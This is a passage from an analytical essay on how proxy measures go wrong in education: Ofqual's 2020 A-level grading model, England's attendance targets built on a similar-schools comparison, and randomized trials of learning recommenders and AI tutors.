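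Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method and the reasons for it. The method's first aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. In Ofqual's public consultation, 89 percent of respondents supported the aims, and 54 percent agreed that statistics should count for more than teachers' grades.

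In outline, the model set A-level grades as follows:

1. Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject.
2. Exam boards worked out what share of the school's pupils had reached each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
3. They used national records to predict A-level grades from GCSE results, both for the school's earlier pupils and for this year's. They then adjusted the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
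4. They gave out the resulting grades in rank order, starting with the highest.

The third step uses the same idea as a value-added model, but it adjusts a whole group's results rather than judging a teacher. The teachers' grades carried more weight where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, based on that year's entry and earlier ones. Ofqual said no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups. For larger groups, Ofqual used the teachers' ranking but not their grades.

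### One pupil's grade

Leila is an invented pupil whose GCSE results were in the top tenth nationally. Over the past three years, 60 pupils at her college took the A level she is taking. None got an A* (the highest grade), 3 got an A and 9 got a B. Those 60 pupils and the 19 others in Leila's class all had GCSE results in the tenth just below the national median. Her teachers rank her first in the class and expect her to get an A*.

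In an example that Ofqual published, 36.1 percent of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.2 percent in the sixth. These figures predict A*s for 0.2 percent of the college's earlier pupils and 2.0 percent of this year's class, which is higher because of Leila. The difference of 1.8 points is added to the college's past rate of zero. The same calculation for the other grades gives:

| | Past results | Adjustment | This year | Pupils out of 20 |
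|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0.4 |
| A or better | 5.0% | +3.7 | 8.7% | 1.7 |
| B or better | 20.0% | +3.9 | 23.9% | 4.8 |

Rounding to whole pupils gives the class no A*s, two As and three Bs, so Leila gets an A. The real procedure had more steps, but a college's past results could limit its best pupil in this way.

Nothing Leila had done could have raised her grade above an A. Her GCSE results affected only the prediction for the class, as one of 20 pupils' results. If pupils like her do as well at her college as they do nationally, about 36% of them would have earned an A* in the exam, but the model would not have awarded any of them one.

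Schools that had been improving faced a similar limit, because the model didn't assume their improvement would continue. Ofqual's reason was that only 0.8 percent of schools had raised their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, so a past rise was a poor guide to the next one.

### The results and the reversal

When A-level results came out on 13 August, almost two in five grades were lower than teachers had submitted. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 percent of grades were the same as the teachers' grade or within one grade of it, but a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

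Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* says the process "did not command public confidence". Within days, the government and Ofqual changed the rule so that each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers the grades awarded under this rule.

Ofqual had good reason to distrust the teachers' grades. Using those grades alone would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

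Even a teacher who follows the instructions exactly can inflate grades. Suppose each of ten pupils has a 70 percent chance of a B and a 30 percent chance of a C. The most likely grade for each is a B, so the teacher submits ten Bs, although an exam would probably have produced about seven Bs and three Cs.

Some schools also graded more generously than others. The final rule used their grades unadjusted, which penalised pupils with cautious teachers. It spared pupils like Leila from losing a grade because of their college's past results, but it made national results at least as high as the teachers had proposed.

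### Sorting the harms

One way to separate the two causes is to imagine the same objective with accurate data, careful checking and enough time.

| Harm | Would better execution have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Louisville pupils without a bus stop | Yes |
| Louisville drivers unprepared for new routes | Yes |
| Louisville buses late because loading took too long | Mostly, but perhaps with more buses |
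| Boston families paying for more after-school care | No |
| Leila getting an A whatever she might have achieved | No |

The late buses are the hardest to classify. A wrong loading time is a factual mistake, but the objective made it more damaging. Spare minutes between runs require more buses, so a program that minimises buses will tend to remove that slack. A planner working by hand might have left ten minutes between two schools out of habit, and a nine-minute error would then have done no harm. The more a district tries to reduce its fleet, the more accurate its loading and travel times have to be.

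Prismatic offers some evidence that a small fleet can work. Anne Arundel County in Maryland had about as many pupils eligible for buses as Louisville and used 519 buses, with only three start times. It had counted how many pupils rode and assigned extra pupils to buses with empty seats. Louisville planned for all 62,702 eligible pupils, but its drivers later counted only 51,109 riders. With better counts, Louisville might have made a similar cut in buses while leaving more time between runs. Anne Arundel is a Prismatic client, so the comparison isn't independent.

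Louisville's shortage was real, but it only partly justifies what the district did. The district also introduced a school-choice plan that its staff expected to require at least 100 more routes. It could have delayed that plan, or tried the new routes at a few schools first, as it had once intended.

In England the model mostly did what Ofqual designed it to do, so the target deserves more of the blame. Keeping national results steady was a defensible aim, but Ofqual could have done that without limiting Leila's college to its past results. It also held each school's results steady in each subject because it didn't trust schools to grade equally strictly. This protected pupils from generous grading at other schools, but it made an exceptional pupil's grade depend on how earlier pupils at her school had done.

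Ofqual's tests couldn't show whether this was acceptable. On 2019 data, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90 percent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. These figures assume that teachers rank their pupils correctly. In earlier research, the correlation between teachers' estimates and actual grades was good but not perfect, at between 0.76 and 0.85. Overall figures also don't show whether the errors fall on the same kinds of pupils. Ofqual found only small differences by sex, ethnicity and poverty, but these checks could miss errors affecting strong pupils at weak schools, who could belong to any of those groups.

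### How far a single case can go

One case is enough to disprove a general claim. England had published its aims, consulted widely and tested its model on past data, so those precautions can't guarantee a result people will accept. When the rules are public, a case can also show how they produced a result. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic for Leila's class and see, without a sample of pupils, that her college's past results kept her from an A*.

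The cause of Louisville's late buses is harder to establish. The district changed its school-choice plan, start times and routes on the same day, and the missing stops, unfamiliar roads and short loading times could each have delayed buses. The GPS records can't show how much delay each one caused. Prismatic's interviews and documents help, but many of the people involved had kept no notes and had reason to blame someone else.

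A single case also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Without new routes, Louisville would have had about 550 drivers for more than 700 routes, and many pupils might have been late or had no bus. No one can know which grades the pupils of 2020 would have earned in exams. The best available comparison for England is the test on 2019 results, and for Louisville it is other districts with driver shortages.

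These cases also cannot show how often such systems fail, because a district whose buses arrive on time has little reason to commission a long investigation. Prismatic cites news reports that two Ohio districts, Cincinnati and Columbus, also had trouble with AlphaRoute's plans. Those reports make Louisville's failure seem less isolated, but they too were written because something went wrong. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of every district that bought such a plan, including those that never made the news.

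## A documented live system: attendance targets for schools in England

Investigators worked out what had happened in Louisville only after the buses had failed. England's attendance targets are still in use, and the government has published enough for outsiders to trace the system from a national goal down to a single school.

In a 2026 policy paper, the government promised to raise attendance by 1.3 percentage points between the school years 2023/24 and 2028/29. According to FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, absence would have to fall from 7.1 to 5.8 percent. That is still above the 4.7 percent of 2018/19, the last full year before the pandemic. The Department for Education now gives most mainstream schools an "attendance baseline improvement expectation" (ABIE), the smallest improvement it expects of them.

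### How the software finds similar schools

The target depends partly on a comparison with similar schools. On 27 November 2025 the Department for Education published a record of how it makes that comparison. Its analysts trained a gradient boosted decision tree on 80 percent of the 2023/24 register data for 1.84 million secondary pupils to predict each pupil's attendance. A decision tree sorts pupils with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are eligible for free school meals, and predicts the average attendance for each group. Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting some of the remaining errors.

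On the other 20 percent, the model's predictions accounted for about 68 percent of the variance in attendance between pupils (R² = 0.681). Its root mean squared error was 7.88 percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses, so it is higher than the average error of about five points. Predicting the average attendance for every pupil would have given a root mean squared error of about 14 points.

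The Department doesn't use the predictions. It keeps the importance weights, which measure how much each variable helped the model to predict, and combines them with "other factors known to be important in managing attendance". With the final weights w, and each school's characteristics on a common scale, the distance between schools A and B is

distance = √(w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Each school's 20 similar schools are the 20 nearest to it by this measure.

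The weights can decide which schools count as similar. Suppose school B differs from school A only in its share of pupils on free meals, by 1 unit, and school C differs from A only in its share with special educational needs, by 1.4 units. With equal weights, B is nearer to A. If free meals have a weight of 0.7 and special needs 0.3, C is nearer, at a distance of 0.77 against 0.84 for B.

Each school's report then lists up to three areas to focus on, such as a year group, where at least a quarter of the 20 similar schools (five) do better. If a school and its 20 similar schools were equally good and differed only by luck, the school would have a 16 in 21 chance (76 percent) of ranking below at least five of the others in any given area. A recommendation to focus on year 9 is therefore weak evidence that a school is handling year 9 badly.

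The Department acknowledges a risk that the report will identify "areas for a school to focus on which would not lead to improvement", so it advises schools to also draw on their own knowledge and a range of other views. The comparison can show that similar schools have better attendance in year 9, but not what they did to get it or whether the same thing would work elsewhere.

The published model also used data only from secondary pupils, because those were the most complete, but primary schools received reports too. The Department expected to add primary pupils to the model later.

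### How the Department sets the target

The Department's record covers the comparison tool but doesn't mention the ABIE, which the Department had launched fifteen days earlier. In *Pupils*, a written answer to Parliament, the education minister Olivia Bailey (2025) said that the Department sets each target from national and school-level data. One factor is how the school's attendance in the previous year compared with that of similar schools.

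The matching method therefore appears to apply to the target too. The target doesn't use the rule for choosing areas to focus on or the predictions for individual pupils, so the error of 7.88 points isn't an error in any school's target. Bailey gave no formula, so a headteacher couldn't recalculate a target from her answer. The Department for Education advertised the targets as "AI-powered", but the only machine learning in its record is the model that helps to choose the comparison schools.

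Official descriptions of the matching differ. Bailey included funding levels and region among the characteristics. The current list on the Department for Education's *Monitor your school attendance* help page has neither, but includes school size and phase (primary or secondary). The Department may have changed the method, or one of the lists may be incomplete.

### Launch, suspension and reissue

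Schools had received anonymous comparisons since the previous school year. On 12 November 2025 the Department added the targets and the names of some higher-performing similar schools. Bailey's letter to governors, published in NGA's *Minister for Early Education writes to governors and trustees about school attendance* (2025), calls the targets "a floor, not a ceiling". (NGA is the National Governance Association.)

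By Friday 14 November the reports were offline. Schools Week's *‘Embarrassing’: AI attendance reports suspended days after launch* quotes a Birmingham headteacher who said his school's attendance figures were wrong. The head of a school group complained that one of its schools, in an area with selective grammar schools, had been matched with schools in areas without them. The Department confirmed that the reports were down but didn't say why.

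The Department reissued the reports the following week. In late November 2025, Schools Week's *Leaders still facing problems with AI attendance reports* described schools that were advised in their new reports to learn from schools hundreds of miles away, or from themselves. Each report ranked the school alongside its 20 matches, then named four strong performers. Two schools near the top of their groups were listed among their own four. The Department replied that this "is not a suggestion they should contact themselves for support".

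The same article reports a poll of 10,000 school staff by Teacher Tapp, a survey company. About 80 percent of headteachers and 82 percent of teachers thought pairing schools wouldn't affect attendance. Teacher Tapp ran the poll soon after a botched launch and asked about the pairing, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of the targets. Sir Kevan Collins, a member of the Department's board, told teachers that "no model is perfect" and that the first year was for testing whether schools recognised their matches.

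Most of these faults were in the execution, and better data and checking could fix them. The targets for 2025/26 were only indicative, but the Department made the targets official from September 2026. Schools' reports now give the improvement the Department expects by the end of 2028/29.

That longer period may remove a bad incentive for schools to spread out their attendance gains. Bailey had described a new minimum each year, based partly on the previous year's attendance. Under such a rule, a school that improved by two points in one year might have to improve again from the higher figure.

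### What attendance stands for

The Department for Education's *Working together to improve school attendance* (2026), guidance that schools must by law take into account, links attendance to attainment, wellbeing and life chances. Its main evidence comes from 2018/19. Absence averaged 8.8 percent among sixteen-year-olds who didn't pass both English and maths at grade 4, 5.2 percent among those who got a grade 4, and 3.7 percent among those with grade 5 or better. The pattern among eleven-year-olds was similar but weaker.

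These are correlations, and illness or trouble at home could lower both attendance and grades. The guidance also cites a finding that 81 percent of children cautioned or sentenced for an offence had at some point been persistently absent, meaning that they missed at least a tenth of sessions (half-days). The share of persistently absent children who offend could be much lower. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pupils are persistently absent at some point, and that 16 of them are among the 20 pupils who commit an offence. Then 80 percent of the offenders had been persistently absent, even though only about 5 percent of the persistently absent pupils offended.

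Attendance is still likely to help, because pupils can't learn from a lesson they miss, and teachers are more likely to notice neglect or abuse in a child they see every day. But the benefit probably depends on why a pupil was away. Moore (2026), in *Tackling absence isn’t just about getting pupils through the gates*, describes a debate over whether falling wellbeing is driving the rise in absence. The Department's guidance calls absence "a symptom". If anxiety keeps a girl at home, a school that gets her to attend without addressing the anxiety has raised its attendance figure but may not have helped her much. This would be a causal Goodhart effect.

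### Attendance as compliance

Parents are also legally required to make sure that a registered pupil attends whenever the school is open, except in allowed cases such as illness, and local authorities can fine or prosecute parents who don't. The register records compliance at only two moments in the day, so a pupil who answers it and then spends the morning in a corridor is counted as present. The guidance suggests that secondary schools may also want to monitor attendance at individual lessons, but the target doesn't include those figures.

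Schools' own duties can become a further proxy. In *School attendance targets 2026*, Murphy (2026) advises schools on behalf of the law firm Browne Jacobson. She expects the schools that fare best to be those that understood their obligations, acted on them "and have the paperwork to prove it". Her checklist includes auditing the data, checking that the software takes every register at the same time and recording the answers to governors' questions. Each step is sensible, but a school could complete them all without any pupil attending more often.

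### Raising the figure without helping pupils

An invented school has 1,000 pupils and an attendance rate of 92 percent. Four of its pupils never come. Any of the following would raise the rate to about 92.4 percent:

| Change | What pupils gain |
|---|---|
| The four start attending every day | A year's schooling each |
| The other 996 each attend about three quarters of a day more per year | A little schooling each |
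| The school records the four as being taught elsewhere | Nothing, unless someone is teaching them |
| The school takes the four off its roll in September | Nothing, unless they go somewhere better |

The third and fourth changes work because of how the Department for Education calculates attendance. Its *Monitor your school attendance* user guide for 2024/25 counts approved off-site education as present. Some other attendance codes, such as the one for a pupil due at a second school that day, remove the session from the calculation. Absences count only up to the date a pupil leaves.

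Schools have legitimate reasons to use all these codes, and the law restricts abuse. A school may remove a pupil's name only on grounds set out in regulations, and must tell the local authority when it does so outside the usual transfer times. Registers are legal records that schools must keep for six years. Every correction must show the original entry, the new entry, the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. The register would therefore show if a clerk had changed a correct mark to a false one, but not if the first entry was false.

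Admissions are harder to police. In 2025/26, pupils with an education, health and care plan, the legal document for those with the greatest special needs, missed 13.6 percent of sessions, compared with 5.8 percent for pupils with no identified special needs. At the invented school, replacing ten pupils who have no identified needs with ten who have plans would lower attendance by only about 0.08 points. Admitting one pupil who never came would lower it by 0.09. A head worried about the target would therefore have little reason to avoid pupils with plans in general, but some reason to avoid a child who had stopped going to school.

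Tidd (2025), a headteacher, predicted effects of this sort in *Why AI attendance targets will make inclusion harder*, published a few days after the launch. He feared that schools would hesitate to admit such pupils, to keep on the roll those waiting for a place in a special school, and to use part-time timetables. The rules support the last worry, because hours missed under a part-time timetable count as absence. His similar concern about alternative provision is weaker, because approved teaching elsewhere counts as attendance.

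No published study seems to have examined whether schools have done any of this because of the ABIE, and the official targets are only three months old. The Department could check for it, because it already collects daily registers with the codes. Signs of gaming would include a rise in off-site codes or in removals from the roll at schools just short of their target, with no similar rise at schools well above or below target.

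### The first year's figures

Absence did not fall in the indicative year, and the safest reading is that it barely changed. *Heatwaves and illness take their toll as annual school attendance falls* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports an official absence rate of 6.93 percent for 2025/26, up 0.06 points on the year before, with persistent absence up 0.35 points to 19.05 percent. The official rises for the individual terms are all larger (0.09, 0.13 and 0.17 points), which is hard to reconcile with the annual change unless they have a different basis. FFT Education's *FFT attendance analysis featured in TES*, which draws on about 10,000 schools, reports a slight fall in absence at secondary level, from 9 to 8.8 percent, and no change at primary.

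This doesn't show that the targets failed. Nearly every mainstream school received one at the same time, in mid-November, so there is no comparable group of schools without them. The Department attributed most of the increase to illness. In the week of 22 June, during an exceptional heatwave, absence reached about 11.8 percent, compared with about 6.2 percent for most of the term before then. Over a 38-week year, the excess adds about 0.15 percentage points to the absence rate. Reaching the national goal from the 2024/25 level requires an improvement of 0.9 points in four years, or a little over 0.2 a year, so one hot week offset about two thirds of a year's required improvement. The Department has promised to interpret progress "thoughtfully" when local shocks affect attendance, according to Schools Week's *AI to set minimum attendance targets for all schools*.

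An average also doesn't show which pupils improved. Between 2023/24 and 2024/25 overall absence fell from 7.15 to 6.78 percent, but the share of pupils who missed at least half their sessions rose from 2.30 to 2.39 percent, according to Schools Week's *Attendance gap for poorer pupils reaches all-time high*. FFT Education Datalab estimated that if that group didn't improve at all, meeting the national goal would require all other pupils, from persistent absentees to regular attenders, to return to pre-pandemic levels. So schools could in principle reach the goal without helping the pupils who miss the most.

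### The Department's defence

The Department argues that comparing a school with similar ones is fairer than comparing it with the national average, and the absence figures support this. In 2025/26, pupils eligible for free school meals missed 11.6 percent of sessions and other pupils missed 5.6 percent. At those rates, a school with half its pupils eligible would have 8.6 percent absence and a school with a tenth eligible would have 6.2 percent, even if both did equally well with each group. Comparing both with the national average would make the first school look 2.4 percentage points worse entirely because of its intake. But if every school with many poor pupils handles absence badly, comparing them only with each other would hide the problem.

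The Department also says that the ABIE "is not an accountability measure" and that it doesn't share the figure with Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. The system doesn't give individual pupils a result, as the 2020 grading model did, and schools can choose their own strategy. Schools that miss the target repeatedly or by a wide margin can expect an offer of help, such as a place in a network led by schools with good attendance. Murphy, a lawyer, expects the Department to escalate persistent cases, but the Department has announced no penalty.

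Inspectors can still see the attendance itself. Since March 2026, their inspection data summary report (IDSR) has included figures from the same daily registers, refreshed every half-term, according to Ofsted's *IDSR* update page. Inspectors also judge schools on attendance and behaviour. Withholding the target probably keeps the extra pressure small, but heads already had a reason to make their attendance figures look better, so any gaming that researchers find will be difficult to blame on the ABIE alone.

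### A similar comparison for attainment

In September 2026 Ofsted gave inspectors a similar-schools comparison for test and exam results. The Department for Education's *Similar schools model for attainment* (2026) uses regression to find the background factors that best account for differences in results between schools.

| | Attendance | Attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of similar schools | 20 | 50 |
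| Method | Importance weights from decision trees | Regression |
| Location considered | Region, according to Bailey in 2025 | No |
| Used to set a target | Yes | No |
| Inspectors see the comparison | No | Yes, but not for deciding grades |

The attainment model deliberately leaves out anything a school can directly influence, including attendance. This is sound, because if the model matched schools on attendance, a school that let attendance fall would be compared with others that had done the same, and its results would look better than they should. But schools partly control some of the remaining factors. For instance, they decide which pupils to list as receiving special needs support, so a school that listed more pupils could get a less demanding comparison.

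*‘Similar schools’: Concern as location not a factor in new Ofsted model* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports other objections. A policy manager at Schools North East, a regional network, said the model does not account for the isolation of coastal and rural schools. Jonny Uttley, a former head of a group of schools, said leaving out permanent exclusions was a major oversight, because removing many pupils changes the results of those who remain. George Leckie, a statistician at the University of Bristol, was surprised that ethnicity was missing. He had found that it was the third most important background factor in pupils' progress between ages 11 and 16.

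The Department replied that ethnicity "did not add substantially to the model", and that including it could invite a legal challenge by suggesting that schools should expect different things of different ethnic groups. This may not contradict Leckie's finding, since Leckie studied progress and the new model predicts attainment. On location, Ofsted replied that prior attainment, disadvantage and pupils' characteristics explain results.

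Ofsted introduced the comparison amid complaints that its inspections penalise schools with poorer intakes. It had analysed more than 900 inspections and acknowledged a relationship between disadvantage and its judgements on achievement, according to Schools Week's *No reinspections despite new context measure, says Ofsted*. Since inspectors are not supposed to base grades on the new data, the comparison seems unlikely to weaken that relationship much.

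## Experiments with learning recommenders and AI tutors

England's attendance targets are hard to evaluate because nearly every mainstream school has one. Learning software is easier to test because it can randomly assign users to different versions. The software also records how much pupils use it (engagement) and how well they do while using it (in-task performance). Developers often treat both measures as proxies for learning, and several recent experiments have tested whether learning rises with them.

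### How a recommender picks the next lesson

Suppose an app recommends lessons by collaborative filtering, which matches learners with similar histories. A pupil has finished lessons 1, 2 and 3, and the app has records of three earlier learners.

| Earlier learner | Lessons finished | Lessons in common with the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 7 | 2 |
| Cara | 3, 8 | 1 |

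Ana and Ben both finished lesson 7, so it scores 3 + 2 = 5. Lesson 8 scores 1, so the app recommends lesson 7. Real systems measure similarity more finely, but they also use the choices of similar learners to predict what a learner will choose. The calculation does not include whether Ana or Ben learned anything. Lesson 7 may be the right next step, or it may be a short video that most people finish.

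A second method uses an expert-drawn map of the subject that shows which lessons teach which skills and often which skills come first. If lesson 7 requires long division and the pupil hasn't passed the division quiz, the program offers a lesson on it. The program optimises progress through the map, so mistakes in the map lead to mistaken advice. The oldest method is a fixed sequence, in which every learner gets the same lessons in the order a teacher chose. It doesn't optimise anything while it runs, although the teacher had some idea of what pupils should know by the end.

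Many recommenders learn from clicks because clicks are plentiful. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such data mostly capture quick reactions, which are easier to predict than considered preferences. Recommendations also influence the next round of clicks. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people saw unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but they differed between otherwise identical groups, and a song's quality poorly predicted its popularity. A lesson at the top of an app's home page could become popular in the same way. However, Lerman is writing about social media, and a pupil with an exam next month may choose more carefully than someone browsing songs.

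### Three recommenders in a prayer app

Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025), in *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, tested all three methods in NamazApp, which teaches beginners how to perform Muslim prayer. They randomly assigned 5,751 learners to one of the methods and followed them for two weeks. The app's staff had written the fixed sequence.

| Method | Learners | Sessions per learner | Recommendations clicked | Mastery score |
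|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar histories | 1,856 | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.39 |
| Fixed sequence | 1,963 | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.46 |
| Map of skills | 1,932 | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.42 |

A recommender that matched learners with similar histories produced 9 percent more sessions than the fixed sequence but a 16 percent lower mastery score. A company that chose its recommender by how often people came back would have picked the one with the lowest mastery. Click rates, a common target for recommenders, barely differed, so they would not have helped the company choose.

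Average mastery divided by average sessions was about 0.08 for both the fixed sequence and the map, and 0.06 for similar histories. By this rough measure, learners who followed the map learned as much per session as those on the fixed sequence, but ended with lower mastery because they came back less often.

The mastery score is itself a proxy. For each skill, the app takes the learner's best result on any exercise or quiz that tests it, counts untried skills as zero, and adds up the results:

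total mastery = best result on skill 1 + best result on skill 2 + …

A learner who gets 0.6 and 0.9 on two quizzes about ritual washing, and never opens the quiz on what invalidates it, has a total of 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. Someone who can already pray correctly but skips the quizzes gets zero. The fixed sequence may have taught more or led more people to the quizzes, and the published averages don't distinguish these effects. The averages are also very low. If each quiz result runs from 0 to 1, an average of 0.46 is less than half the maximum score for one skill.

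Askarbekuly and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and say that a larger and longer experiment could establish statistically significant differences between the methods. With groups of this size, the gap in mastery between similar histories and the fixed sequence would be significant by the usual test if individual scores had a standard deviation below about 1.2. A standard deviation that low is plausible, but a few keen learners who finished dozens of quizzes could push it higher. The experiment was also too short, at two weeks, to show whether anyone was still praying correctly a few months later.

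Another experiment gives a reason to be wary of mastery scores from inside an app. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, tested a mastery rule for maths exercises. More pupils got three answers in a row correct under the rule, but the rule alone did not improve their results on a later test. The most encouraging later results came from combining the rule with an AI tutor, and even these were only marginally significant.

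### Good practice, worse exams

In-task performance is an even less reliable guide when the software can do the task. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in maths classes. Some practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a version instructed to protect learning by giving hints and withholding answers. A third group had no AI. All then took an exam without AI.

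According to the preprint abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils using the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than pupils without AI, and those using the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never used AI. The hint-giving version largely removed this harm, but its much larger practice gain did not lead to a comparable gain in the exam.

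These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group had averaged 30 percent in both practice and the exam, users of the plain chatbot would have averaged about 44 percent in practice and 25 percent in the exam. A school that saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were successful.

Practice scores normally reflect skill because pupils have to produce the answers themselves. A chatbot that supplies answers raises the score without improving the skill, which is a causal Goodhart effect. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils tried to use the plain version of the chatbot as a "crutch".

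Other experiments have found benefits from chatbots with few restrictions. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam that rewarded good results. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without ordinary AI tools, then all took a test without AI. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the gain was still there a week later. Essay quality, the study's measure of higher-order skills, changed little.

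The most likely reason for the difference is that the students used the AI for different things. In the maths classes, it could do the work that students were meant to practise. Students learning new material can ask the AI to explain it, but they still have to understand the explanation. University students may also be better than teenagers at resisting the temptation to ask for the answer, especially when the exam carries a reward.

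A Stanford review from November 2026 supports the first explanation, though not strongly. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* reports that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the review, about 3 percent, could test cause and effect. That is up from 20 of 800 in an earlier Stanford count, according to the newsletter article *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026).

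### Three trials of AI tutors in 2026

Three large trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes over at least several weeks. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, covers secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, covers middle schools in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers a large public university in the United States.

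| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 schools | 2,379 students, 30 instructors |
| Engagement | 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours requested | 30 more minutes of practice a week, little use of the tutor | Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 SD |
| Outcome measure | Maths test by an outside firm | District's regular maths test | Final course grades |
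| Effect on outcome | +0.26 SD | About +0.06 SD a year | −0.37 SD within the same course |

(SD stands for standard deviations.)

In Sierra Leone, half of the maths classes in each year group used Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each lesson, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, then led a discussion. Engagement and test scores rose. The 95 percent confidence interval for the test gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

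Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired a separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The comparison still can't isolate the chatbot's effect, because pupils in the other classes didn't have the devices or the new lesson format, although their teachers had the same training. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 pupils took the final test and 1,423 were in the balanced panel, which normally means they took both tests.

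*Teaching with Gemini* equates the gain of 0.258 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That comparison holds only if pupils in low- and middle-income countries normally gain just 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations or so a year. Pupils who started with higher scores benefited more. The report's estimated effect is about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average, but only 0.06 for one who started equally far below it. A district that bought the tutor to help its weakest pupils could therefore report a good average gain while those pupils gained very little.

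### What counted as use in Tennessee

The Tennessee trial ran for two school years. Within each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which year groups would use Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial maths sessions. The other year groups continued with their usual lessons, which often included other maths software.

Khanmigo's success depends on the measure of engagement. About 96 percent of the pupils sent it at least one message. But a tutor should be most useful when a pupil gets something wrong, and the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions where that happened. Of all the messages, 39 percent were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically,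 but pupils' use of the tutor did not detectably change.

Maths scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations a year, though this estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly all the gain came in the second year, when pupils practised more. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar gains per hour of practice, so the exercises could account for the whole improvement. Practice minutes were a better guide to learning than the number of pupils who had tried the tutor.

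Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy did not design or run the trial. The 0.14 is an estimate for pupils who took part for the whole of the second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing that year's effect, 0.084, by the share of pupils still in remedial maths, about 0.61. This method is fair if pupils stop benefiting when they leave remedial maths, but it gives too high a figure if they keep some of the benefit.

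Pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis. Following only those who stayed would have excluded the pupils who had gained the most. Similarly, a vendor's dashboard that shows only current users can make a useful program look ineffective.

Some of the gain could be specific to the district test, as with the score inflation that researchers found in American states. Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on the district test to choose their exercises, which cover the same four areas of maths as the test. Oreopoulos and Low registered the state's annual test as a second main outcome and plan to add its results, which would help show whether the gain extends beyond the district test.

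### Opposite results at universities

In the university trial, engagement and grades both fell. A drop of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. When courses without a comparison section were included, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations and the evidence was weaker. Estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

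Lower participation on the course website doesn't necessarily mean that students were disengaged, because a student who asks the tutor to explain a lecture may have less need to open the notes. The fall in grades makes a harmless explanation less likely. But the most reliable estimate compares sections of the same course, and with only 30 instructors, differences in how they teach or mark could still affect it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the trial with another by the same researcher, which found tentative evidence that a little AI-supported maths practice might help struggling middle-school pupils.

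An even larger experiment, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), also found a benefit. It covered 7,200 students in 55 science and maths classes. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, with technical support from the researchers. When measuring learning, the researchers left out classes that allowed AI in the exam, so help from AI could not inflate the results as it had inflated practice scores in the high-school experiment.

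The instructors' role may partly explain the difference between the two trials. An instructor who builds a tool for a course can fit it to the lectures and change it when students misuse it. Instructors who join such a project may also be unusually enthusiastic, so a university that required all instructors to build an AI tool might see a smaller gain. The outcome measures also differ, because a final grade can include coursework and participation as well as exams.

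### Learning from pupils who don't exist

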